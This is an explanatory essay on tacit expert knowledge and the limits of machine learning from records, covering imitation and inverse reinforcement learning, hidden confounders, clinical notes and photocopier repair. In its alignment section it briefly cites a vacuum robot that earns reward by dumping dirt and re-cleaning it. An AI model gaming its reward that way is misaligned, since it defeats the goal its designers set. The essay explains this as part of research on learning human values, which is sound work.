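# Tacit expert knowledge and the limits of learning from records

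## Learning from records of what experts do

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but does not state, either because they cannot or because nobody asked. It matters to machine learning because many systems now learn from records of what people did, such as which drug a doctor prescribed, which road a driver took, or when a nurse picked up the phone. These records rarely include everything that informed the person's decision, so a system that infers what people want from their actions usually has to do so without a full record of their reasons.

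A *record* (or log) is the stored data about a case that a learner can read, such as vital signs, orders, notes or clicks. The *behavioural trace* is the part of the record that shows what a person did, as opposed to what they saw, thought or wanted. For example, a doctor's order for a blood test is a trace. The doctor may have ordered the test because the patient's skin looked grey, without recording the greyness. The greyness is then an *unrecorded input*, something the expert perceived and acted on that is not in the record. Economists call this private information.

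Write $x$ for what the record holds about a situation, $u$ for what the expert sees but the record lacks, and $a$ for the action the expert takes. The expert chooses $a$ in the light of both $x$ and $u$. The learner gets $x$ and $a$. (The letters vary between fields. In robotics $u$ is usually the action itself, as it is in the textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.)

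### Copying, inferring goals, and learning from results

The most direct way to learn from an expert is to copy. *Behaviour cloning* means training a model to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation, then letting it act on its predictions. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train image classifiers. Each training example is a pair $(x, a)$ of a recorded situation and the expert's action, and training minimises the average difference between the model's actions and the expert's. It uses neither the expert's reasons nor the outcomes. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action for any given state. An unrecorded input undermines this inference even when the expert is excellent, because two cases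 with the same $x$ may call for different actions. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the aim of cloning as replicating the expert, and in general not doing better.

A more ambitious approach is to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. A *reward function* describes an agent's goal numerically. In chess it can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed actions, using an assumption about how the agent chooses them. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate IRL to the economic concept of revealed preference and stress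 that this assumption is unavoidable, because behaviour implies nothing about preferences unless we specify how preferences produce behaviour.

The crudest such assumption is that the agent always takes the best action. A common softer version makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(Q(x,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(x,a')/\sigma)}$$

Here $Q(x,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the choices are. The agent almost always picks the best option when $\sigma$ is near zero, and picks more or less at random when $\sigma$ is very large. An IRL algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the logged actions most probable.

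A reward function is worth the effort of estimating because it can guide behaviour in situations the demonstrations never covered. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Google Maps, whose engineers used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route (traffic, distance, hills, safety, scenery). The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

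*Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019) lists three inputs that IRL needs: measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment. Logs contain a lot of behaviour, but only those sensory inputs that an instrument recorded or somebody typed in.

Finally, if the record also includes what happened to each patient afterwards, an algorithm can search for the actions that led to better outcomes and recommend those, whatever the expert did. This is called offline reinforcement learning, "offline" because the algorithm learns from a fixed log instead of experimenting on patients. Unlike cloning, this method could in principle beat the expert, and clinical papers have reported improvements of 10 to 32 percent over physicians' decisions.

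Experts choose treatments for reasons that the records may omit. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded variable that affects both the action taken and the outcome, which makes the data misleading about the action's effect. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a clinic where doctors adjust treatment using recorded measurements plus "unrecorded clinical judgment", and the hidden context behind it also affects patients' outcomes. Standard offline methods assume there are no hidden confounders, so their results are biased when one exists, as the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

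Confounding can distort an evaluation even when the confounder is recorded. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry. In one seemingly standard analysis, a policy learned from the registry seemed to beat the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) on a reward based mainly on each patient's disability score at three months. But patients who arrived sicker got more intensive treatment and also ended up worse, and that link can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by patients' initial condition, the advantage shrank to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). The subtraction probably also removes some real benefit, perhaps a quarter of it by Rhee's estimates, but that is far too little to explain the drop. Rhee could make this correction because the registry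 recorded severity, so the same method wouldn't work for a confounder missing from the records.

### Why anyone would learn values this way

Unrecorded inputs are a nuisance for engineers trying to copy skills. They matter more widely because some researchers also hope to learn human values from behaviour.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The usual way to build an AI system is to write down an objective and have the machine optimise it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that this approach cannot work as a foundation for more capable machines, because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a common example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning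 up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. Russell gives a harder example, a system that recommends medical treatments. It ought to reflect what patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, and nobody can write all of that down in advance for each case.

In place of a fixed objective, Russell proposes that the machine's only aim should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. IRL is the obvious tool for that last part. There is also a lot of behaviour to learn from. Supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task, whereas for IRL, as the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans observe, any record of human behaviour is potential data, from Facebook's logs to history books.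 (They go on to warn that a wrong model of what people knew when they acted can lead to wrong conclusions about what they value.)

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues treat learning what people want as a cooperative game, rather than having a robot only watch people and infer their goals. The human knows the reward function and the robot doesn't, but both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to find out more. This addresses two problems with learning by watching. The easier one is that a robot that adopted human rewards as its own would learn to want coffee after watching people in the morning, which can be fixed by giving it the fixed aim of serving the human. The harder one is that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee, for example, doesn't show the robot where the spare supplies are.

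This improves on passive watching, but in the basic version of the game the human and the robot both observe the current state of the world at every step, and the human's only private information is what the human wants. Real experts also have private information about the situation. The robot must then infer both what the expert wanted and what the expert saw from the same actions, and if it is wrong about one, it can draw a false conclusion about the other.

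### An invented ward

A small example makes these problems easier to calculate with. The ward is invented, and so are its numbers.

Every patient on the ward has the same borderline vital signs, so $x$ is identical for all of them. A quarter of the patients are "not their usual self". A person's *usual state* is how that person normally is, and an expert or a relative judges changes against it. Perhaps a talkative man has gone quiet, or a woman who always finishes her lunch has left it. The nurse sees this change, but it isn't in the record. For these patients $u = 1$, and for everyone else $u = 0$. The action $a$ is whether the nurse escalates by calling a doctor, which she does exactly when $u = 1$.

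| | Share of patients | Deteriorate without escalation | Deteriorate with escalation | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not their usual self ($u = 1$) | 25% | 40% | 10% | Escalates |
| Their usual self ($u = 0$) | 75% | 2% | 2% | Does not escalate |

The record contains the vital signs, the call if there was one, and whether the patient later deteriorated, but not the $u$ column. A cloning algorithm and an IRL algorithm would use the vital signs and the calls. An algorithm that learns from outcomes would also use the deteriorations.

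In this ward, $u$ is an unrecorded input because the nurse acts on it, and also a hidden confounder because it affects what happens to the patient. An unrecorded input need not be a confounder. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people act on "shocks" that they observe and the analyst does not, so deliberate choices can look random to the analyst. The standard version assumes that, given the recorded state and the action, the shocks don't affect what happens next. For example, a driver's whim may change the route but doesn't affect the traffic. The nurse's cue violates this assumption because it carries information about what will happen to the patient next.

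The invented example also favors the nurse by assuming that her impression is informative and that she always acts on it. Only evidence from real clinicians can show whether their impressions carry this kind of information or are partly or mostly noise.

### Who knew what

It is easy to run together several quite different ways in which a record can fail to match what the expert knew.

An expert on a hospital ward knows more than the record contains. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives a commercial example: airline staff set profit margins using seasonal patterns and outside events that are missing from the dataset. Their prices respond sensibly to this information, but a learner can't tell from the data what they are responding to. The staff do know the missing information, though, so one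 could ask them for it or start recording it.

Sometimes the record holds more than the expert knew. A nurse might make a decision at half past two, before the laboratory files an alarming blood result at three, or the result might already be in the file but she never opens it. An algorithm that treats the whole file as if she had seen it may wrongly infer that she gives little weight to alarming blood results. The analyst then needs to know which parts of the record she had seen when she acted, rather than what hidden cues she used. A machine also has its best chance of outperforming the expert in this situation, because it can use information she didn't have.

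Some factors are neither known to the expert nor recorded. In the airline example, fluctuating operating costs push the actual ticket prices up or down, and the staff don't know about these fluctuations when they set their margins. The logged price therefore reflects both the staff's decision and the fluctuations, and questioning the staff would not separate the two. Shao and colleagues use "hidden confounders" for both the variables that only the expert sees and those that nobody sees, and they show that an imitator has to treat the two kinds differently. It should try to reproduce the expert's response to the seasons, but not the effects of the cost fluctuations. A factor that nobody sees needn't be a confounder, though. An infection that no one on the ward has noticed yet, and that shows in neither the vital signs nor the patient's manner, makes the outcome worse without influencing the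 nurse's choice. It therefore adds chance variation to the outcomes but does not bias a judgement of what escalation does.

The record of an expert's behaviour is often not enough to determine which of these situations produced it. On the invented ward, a nurse escalates one in four patients with identical vital signs. Her record would look the same, on average, if she gave each of these patients a random one-in-four chance of being escalated.

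## Which kinds of unspoken knowledge a machine can learn from data

The nurse on the invented ward never writes down why she calls a doctor, whether or not she could explain it. Most writing on tacit knowledge is about people who can't explain what they do, but for a machine that learns from the nurse's records, it matters more whether those records include what she responded to.

### Knowing more than one can tell

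The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle, but not how he kept his balance.

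Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. When we recognise a face, we rely on features such as the eyes and mouth, but we attend to the face. He thought we can describe what we attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what we merely rely on.

There may still be a rule. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the one that cyclists follow. A rider who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. At speed $v$ and tilt $\theta$, with $g$ for gravity, the curve that balances the tilt has radius

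$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

so a rider going twice as fast needs a curve four times as wide. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and a beginner who learned the formula would still fall off.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that doing something intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly. If consulting it well required consulting another rule first, the consulting would never end and nobody would ever act.

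Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. To know where the station is, you must know of some place that the station is there. Similarly, they argued, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know of some way of riding that it is a way for you to ride. People can use this knowledge without first consulting it, so Ryle's regress does not arise. They can also have it without the ability, like a pianist who has lost her arms but still knows how to play. Yet you can't learn to cycle by having someone point at a cyclist and tell you "that is a way to ride". Stanley and Williamson explain this by saying that you must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", but critics have complained that this is Ryle's knowing how under another name.

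The dispute makes little difference to what a machine can learn from records, because both sides can accept that a good cyclist may have nothing useful to write down.

### Lasers, banister rails and sapphire

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by why it stays unspoken. *Relational* tacit knowledge is unspoken "for no deep reason", such as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks the only thing that stops us from using instructions for it is how our bodies happen to work. On the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, a rider might have time to follow written steps.

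*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they can't judge whether an imperfect loaf is good enough, because that depends on what people accept. Collins believes people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but he sees no prospect of doing the same for collective knowledge.

These distinctions grew out of a study of laser builders. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later members of five North American laboratories. Several of the people he interviewed had tried to build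 it from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one.

The details missing from the documents were often mundane. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a capacitor about the size of a car battery, which the circuit diagram showed connected to the laser's top electrode. A newcomer would naturally stand it on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. The successful groups hung it upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which reduced its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current). Builders could copy this arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

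Advice could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. But a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some competing scientists deliberately withheld information, answering a visitor's questions but volunteering nothing. Adequate written instructions may therefore have been possible, and Collins now classes much of what the builders lacked as relational knowledge.

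Asking the expert doesn't always help, though, because an interviewer won't know to ask about a habit that nobody has noticed. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories fell short by a factor of about eight until 1999, when a Glasgow group came much closer after working alongside a physicist from Moscow. Collins notes that an expert may have a habit that matters without realising it, and that a visitor may pick it up without either of them noticing.

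### The rule and the inputs

Collins's categories describe how knowledge passes between people. A machine that has only a log can't learn by visiting a laboratory. Whether it can learn what an expert knows depends on whether the expert can state the rule and whether the record contains the inputs to it, two conditions that are easy to confuse.

| | The record holds the inputs | The record lacks the inputs |
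|---|---|---|
| The expert can state the rule | Calling a doctor when blood pressure falls below a set figure | Calling a doctor because a daughter remarks that her father isn't making sense today |
| The expert cannot state the rule | Recognising a face in a photograph; cycling, if sensors log tilt, speed and steering | A nurse's sense that a patient smells wrong; cycling, if the log holds only the route |

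Face recognition is Polanyi's example of something we can do but can't explain, and machines now do it well. A labelled photograph includes both what a person would use to recognise the face and the name that goes with it. A model can learn the relation between the two without anyone putting it into words.

The daughter's remark is the opposite case. Any nurse could state the rule that a doctor should be called if a relative says a normally lucid man is confused. But if nobody types in the remark, the log shows only a call that followed unremarkable vital signs. The smell is also missing from the log, and the nurse couldn't say what was wrong with it. If an instrument recorded it, a model might learn to tell. Cycling appears twice in the table because its place depends on the sensors, although the cyclist's skill is the same in both cases.

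In the notation used earlier, a learner that sees the situation $x$ and the action $a$ but not the unrecorded input $u$ can at best recover

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, u)$$

If $u$ plays no part in the decision, this is the expert's rule, and a flexible enough model with enough examples can approximate it. If $u$ does play a part, the model can learn only the expert's average decision over cases it can't tell apart. On the invented ward this average is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$. A model can learn that number exactly and still be unable to identify which patients need a doctor. Its most accurate prediction for each patient is "no call", which is right 75 percent of the time and misses every patient the nurse would have escalated. A bigger model or a longer log wouldn't help, even though the nurse's rule can be stated in one short sentence.

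A machine can learn a rule that experts can't state only if the records contain enough examples of the situations that matter, in enough detail. If the records leave out something experts use, the omission matters less when something recorded varies with it. For example, a patient's grey skin may go with a low blood count. If only the blood count is recorded, the machine loses only the information that the blood count doesn't provide.

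### From interviews to examples

Early attempts to automate expertise relied on explicit rules. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) recounts how the builders of *expert systems*, popular in the 1980s, interviewed specialists and tried to turn their answers into code. MYCIN, a Stanford system that suggested antibiotics, ran on several hundred if–then rules. Getting such rules out of experts was slow and the results were incomplete, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The rules also went out of date unless somebody kept revising them.

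Expert systems had one advantage over models trained on logs. A doctor using MYCIN answered a series of questions about the patient, so the program could use any information its designers had thought to ask for, even if it was not in the patient's file.

In a 2014 paper on employment, the economist David Autor gave the popular name "Polanyi's paradox" to the problem that programmers can't write down a procedure nobody can describe. He used it to explain why computers had taken over so much bookkeeping but so little cleaning or persuading. Autor thought engineers could get round the problem by simplifying the surroundings until a machine could cope without judgement, or by giving a machine examples and letting it work out the rule. He was fairly cautious about how much the second approach had achieved.

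In chess, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole, in a way that nobody can fully explain, and that no computer would beat one. As Collins describes, computers first won by calculating further ahead, and deep learning systems later surpassed everyone by playing millions of games against themselves. The grandmasters' inability to explain what they saw didn't prevent this. Everything they were looking at was on the board, and the rules of chess define a win, so the deep learning systems didn't need examples of expert play.

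Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested directly whether a model can find a rule that experts have trouble stating. Earlier researchers had collected expert teachers' replies to children's mistakes in online maths lessons and interviewed four expert tutors to produce a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to describe how the teachers were thinking. They then had GPT-4o reply to new mistakes using one guide or the other. On a ten-point scale, replies written with the model's guide scored 0.25 points higher than those written with the experts' guide. When novice human tutors used the guides, the model's version narrowed their gap to the experts by a further 0.52 points.

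These gains were modest and came mostly from replies that sounded more caring. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, and it rated its own guided replies above those of the expert teachers, so it may favour a warm style. Still, the experts' replies seem to have contained something about tone that their stated rules mostly left out. The model could find it because the pupil's mistake and the teacher's reply were both in the text.

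### Choosing experiments

"Research taste" sounds much harder to learn from data. Researchers use the phrase to mean a sense of which problems are interesting, which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part that concerns experiments. They gave human experts and AI models the same eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. In all, 24 experts took part, with at least two trying each problem, and their best attempt at each problem set the standard.

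Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach a given score in roughly less than half the time. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly because of salaries. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

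Jaffe and Sherburn measured the models' results, not how closely their judgement resembled the experts', so the models may be succeeding with a different kind of judgement. The transcripts show signs of this. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either.

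The setting also suited a machine because humans and models got all their information about the experiments from the same files and reports, and a quick, reliable score showed whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from two older models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test the choice of which problem to work on.

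*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) comes closer to testing that part of taste, and the machines did worse on it. The study compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas later did. The agents often chose the same problems and motivations as the humans, but much less often the same concrete approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Because a proposal that no human pursued may still be good, the comparison measures quality less than it measures agreement with a research community, which is what Collins means by collective knowledge.

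### Does collective knowledge require membership?

Collins has long argued that machines lack collective knowledge because they aren't members of society. He has refined this argument in response to large language models. Collins (2024) accepts that they come much closer to human socialisation than expert systems did, because they absorb a society's language instead of a list of its rules. But he argues that they start with everything on the internet at once and miss the early stage, in which a small child learns from a few trusted people that things have stable names and that statements can be true or false.

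Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They decided not to pursue it, telling him, among other things, that they had never heard of the author or the journal and that attacks on relativity were out of date. Collins and Thorne call such judgements tacit and say that physicists acquire them largely through conversation in small groups, to which language models have no access.

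Yet the physicists could state their reasons. A model would lack the background, such as whose opinion is respected in the field and which arguments everyone is tired of. Much of this supposedly collective knowledge therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as the daughter's remark. *More problems of large language models*, a 2026 follow-up to Collins's 2024 paper, also attributes the models' failures mainly to their sources of information.

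Collins and Thorne's main experiment is less convincing. It is a variation on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant who wants a car picks one of three boxes, two of which hold goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant does best to switch to the remaining box. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025 all 20 language models they tried still recommended switching. Ten people who answered the same question all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

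Collins and Thorne originally had 14 human replies but discarded four, including a bare "yes", which is in effect what the models answered. They predict that later models will pass, because by then people will have written about the puzzle. If a failure shows a lack of socialisation and a success shows only that the answer has reached the internet, we can't learn much from the puzzle. They admit that an earlier case puzzled them. ChatGPT coped perfectly with a version Collins had made up, in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes.

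Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested something closer to real expertise by asking several models to write up the discovery of a neutron star of ten solar masses orbiting a black hole of a thousand solar masses. Only one or two models pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that the detector couldn't have picked up such a system. The mass limit is in the published literature, so the models that missed it failed to use recorded knowledge, which is a different problem from lacking knowledge that experts pass on only in person.

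Collins and Thorne conclude that language models fail as soon as a question is new enough that nobody has written about it. Jaffe and Sherburn's results count against this, because they built their problems from scratch and checked that no solutions were online. Collins and Thorne do accept that machines may succeed in what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the methods and progress means solving set puzzles. Problems with a quick and reliable score arguably fit that description. This leaves a much narrower claim, that machines struggle where a community hasn't yet settled what counts as a good result.

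Other critics doubt that collective knowledge exists. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from interacting with one another, and that he mistakes this for knowledge held by the group itself. If so, newcomers learn from particular conversations and corrections, which someone could in principle record. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models to writing, print and markets, which also let people access and rearrange what others have created. On this view, a model can pass on a group's knowledge without belonging to the group.

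Collins isn't a physicist, but after decades among gravitational-wave researchers he has twice passed an "Imitation Game", a test in which an outsider tries to answer questions as a member of the group would. He learned mainly by talking to people. Collins and Thorne can imagine a language model learning the same way, by listening in on such a community, though they think it would still lack a general training in physics, as he does. They hope to study what happens when models learn from speech as well as writing.

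## How observations are lost between the expert and the record

Hospital wards also rely largely on spoken communication, most of which leaves no record for a learner to read. Suppose the talkative man on the invented ward goes quiet one afternoon. His nurse has to notice this, decide what it means, act on it and write it down, and part of the observation can be lost at each step.

### From the bedside to the file

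A patient thanks his nurse in one word when she brings his tablets, whereas yesterday he told her all about his allotment. A nurse on her first shift with him would just see a quiet man. The nurse who knows him takes in more than she could list, such as a slower answer or a newspaper still folded, some of it unconsciously. Other facts never reach the staff. The 2025 review *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* lists language barriers and sensitive conditions that patients don't disclose among the causes of gaps in records.

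A clinician decides that her patient isn't himself after dismissing two harmless explanations, that he slept badly and that his daughter cancelled a visit. The record rarely includes the explanations an expert dismissed or how confident she was. If the chart offers only "alert" and "confused", she marks him "alert", and the change she noticed goes unrecorded.

Then she phones the doctor and says he's just not right. She also moves him to a bed near the nurses' station and looks in on him every half hour. The log will probably show the call and perhaps the move, but not the extra looks. A decision not to do something is even harder to see. *Deep Learning on Electronic Medical Records is doomed to fail* (2022), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, describes nurses who could see that a patient was well and didn't bother with a pulse oximeter, the finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood.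 The software saved the empty field as 0, so a recorded oxygen level of 0 percent was correlated with good health.

A nurse with other patients waiting may write only "doctor informed, bloods taken" in the record, though the sheet of paper in her pocket may have a better account. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* distinguishes the documents nurses produce for administration, most of which go into the medical record, from the notes they make for their own clinical work, most of which don't. The nurses found their own notes more useful.

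### Good reasons for bad records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran into such gaps while trying to study something else. As Garfinkel recounts in *"Good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records* (1967), a chapter he wrote with the help of Egon Bittner, his team wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. They planned to follow applicants through the clinic's files from first contact to last, and expected that a closely supervised team could extract what they needed. After a trial they decided that the job called for sociology graduates, and they encouraged these coders to infer whatever the files didn't state outright. The coders still came back with much less than the plan required. These are some of the results for 661 cases:

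| Item | Stated in the file | Inferred by the coders | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Patient's age | 91.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Nature of the patient's complaints | 90.9% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| Reason for turning a patient down | 71.4% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Patient's occupation | 39.0% | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| Patient's motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 39.6% | 32.0% |

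The files were excellent on who saw the patient, fairly good on the complaint and the diagnosis, and poor on how the clinicians had assessed the patient. The team gave up completely on some items, including the kind of treatment the clinic had recommended and the reasons for ending it.

Garfinkel thought carelessness was the least interesting explanation for gaps in clinic records. Part of the trouble was the time needed to collect information. Staff can see a patient's age and sex at a glance, but a job history takes an interview, and whenever somebody proposed recording a new item, people at the clinic asked how much of a nurse's time it would take. Staff also had to collect information for future purposes that nobody could yet name, and it is hard to stay motivated to do that. Nurses in Saudi Arabia described much the same problem in *Registered Nurses' Perspectives on Documenting Social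 Determinants of Health* (2026). They saw little follow from the social information they recorded, which made them less willing to record it thoroughly.

More money for clerks would not have closed the gaps, Garfinkel argued, because forms create difficulties of their own. A clinician who knows a case well may find both "yes" and "no" misleading. He can write a note in the margin, but he knows of many such cases and many such boxes, so if he did this consistently he would never finish. If he ticks a box to be helpful, he distorts the case. When a clinic changes its procedures, the meaning of a box can change too, while the printed words stay the same. (A model trained on ten years of these forms would treat the old ticks and the new ones as equivalent.)

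Writing candidly could also harm the writer's career, since nobody could predict who might later use a file to check up on whom. Patients are now possible readers too, because US federal law supports their right to see their own psychiatric records. A psychiatrist may fear that the raw notes would cause shame or anger, or may feel insecure about poor record-keeping, according to Psychiatric Times.

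Garfinkel's central explanation is that staff kept the clinic's files more as a lawyer keeps papers, so that if anyone later challenged the clinic, they could put together a case that it had treated the patient properly. His team had tried to read the files like a ledger of instalment payments, from which anyone who knows the rules can work out the balance and see at once if an entry is missing. Staff couldn't know in advance what they would have to show, so scattered and suggestive notes suited them well. They wrote for colleagues who knew the people involved and how the clinic worked, and who could supply whatever was missing.

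This part of the argument is hard to test, because almost any note or gap could prove useful in a later defence. Garfinkel studied one clinic in detail and didn't measure how many omissions each motive accounted for. His points about cost, forms and candour are easier to accept, and they don't depend on the legal theory.

Electronic records have closed some of the gaps. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts*, a review of 40 studies, cites several that found electronic records more complete than paper ones, perhaps partly because the software prompts clinicians for particular items. But in a small study of US veterans' clinics, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), 8 percent of notes lacked an assessment and plan, 18 percent lacked a follow-up plan and 26 percent lacked test results. Some of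 the visits without test results may have had none worth reporting, but a reader can't tell which from the notes.

### What doctors leave out for each other

The sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff reversed Garfinkel's title in their 1996 study of British general practitioners, *Documents and professional practice: "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records*. The doctors' paper notes were very brief but usually sufficient for the next consultation. A doctor could leave out the diagnosis if the prescription implied it, and a colleague would interpret each entry using the ones around it.

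A new computer system was supposed to improve on this by producing precise data for a national database. It made doctors go through the record in a set order, separated items that used to appear side by side, and limited the length of entries. The doctors found it so awkward to use with a patient in the room that they kept paper notes as well and ended up with two unsatisfactory records.

Omissions of this kind may be less of a problem for a machine than they seem. If a drug nearly always implies a particular diagnosis, a model trained on enough complete entries can fill in the incomplete ones. *Tasks as needs* (Lederman, Lederman and Verspoor, 2022) listed information that clinicians fill in implicitly among the things that medical language software struggled with, but language models have since become much better at interpreting text. They still can't reconstruct information that was left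 out because two doctors both knew the particular patient. For example, if neither doctor ever wrote down that Mrs Hughes plays down her pain, a model can't learn this from other entries.

### Stories about photocopiers

The records of photocopier repair had similar gaps. The anthropologist Julian Orr spent years studying Xerox's service technicians. According to Orr and Crowfoot (1992), in *Design by Anecdote*, the company measured the technicians' work by calls taken, calls closed, time spent and parts used. The technicians' own job forms added only numbers for the affected areas of the machine and a crude description of the problem, as Orr (2000) reports in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*. The company's official position was that a technician needed only to read the manual and use hand tools.

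SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026) retells one of Orr's cases, in which a copier kept crashing and its error codes didn't match the crashes. The manual listed fixes by error code, so it didn't help, and the only official option left was to replace the machine. The technician called in a specialist, who couldn't explain the fault either. For five hours the two swapped stories about other copiers with similar symptoms and tested each story against the machine, reaching a diagnosis after about a dozen stories.

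Another story popular among the technicians is about a copier that suddenly started producing very faint copies. The technician could find no cause and changed the toner because there was nothing else left to try, and the copies came out dark again. Then a user mentioned that he had recently refilled the toner bottle himself, with toner made for a machine that uses the opposite electrical polarity. A job form for that visit would list faint copies, new toner and a working copier. A model trained on such forms could learn to change the toner when copies are faint, but it would have no way to learn that someone should ask who has been refilling the bottle.

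Stories suit this work partly because the listener can interrupt. Technicians told them in a very compressed form and added detail when a colleague needed it. Orr's colleagues later helped to build Eureka, a database where technicians could write up tips for one another, but only about 20 percent of them ever contributed. One man described two recent fixes to Orr with great enthusiasm, but his voice went flat when Orr asked about writing them up. The technicians talked freely about their repairs, so they do not seem to have been withholding expertise on purpose, as workers sometimes do. Most of them found their own practice unremarkable. After ten years with a product, they knew they did both more and less than the manual specified, but they had trouble identifying anything in their practice that would be new to somebody else.

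Orr admits he doesn't really know why so few technicians wrote tips. Almost every technician he met said Eureka had been useful, so the tips that were written contained real knowledge. That counts against any claim that the stories were impossible to write down.

### The same number, a different change

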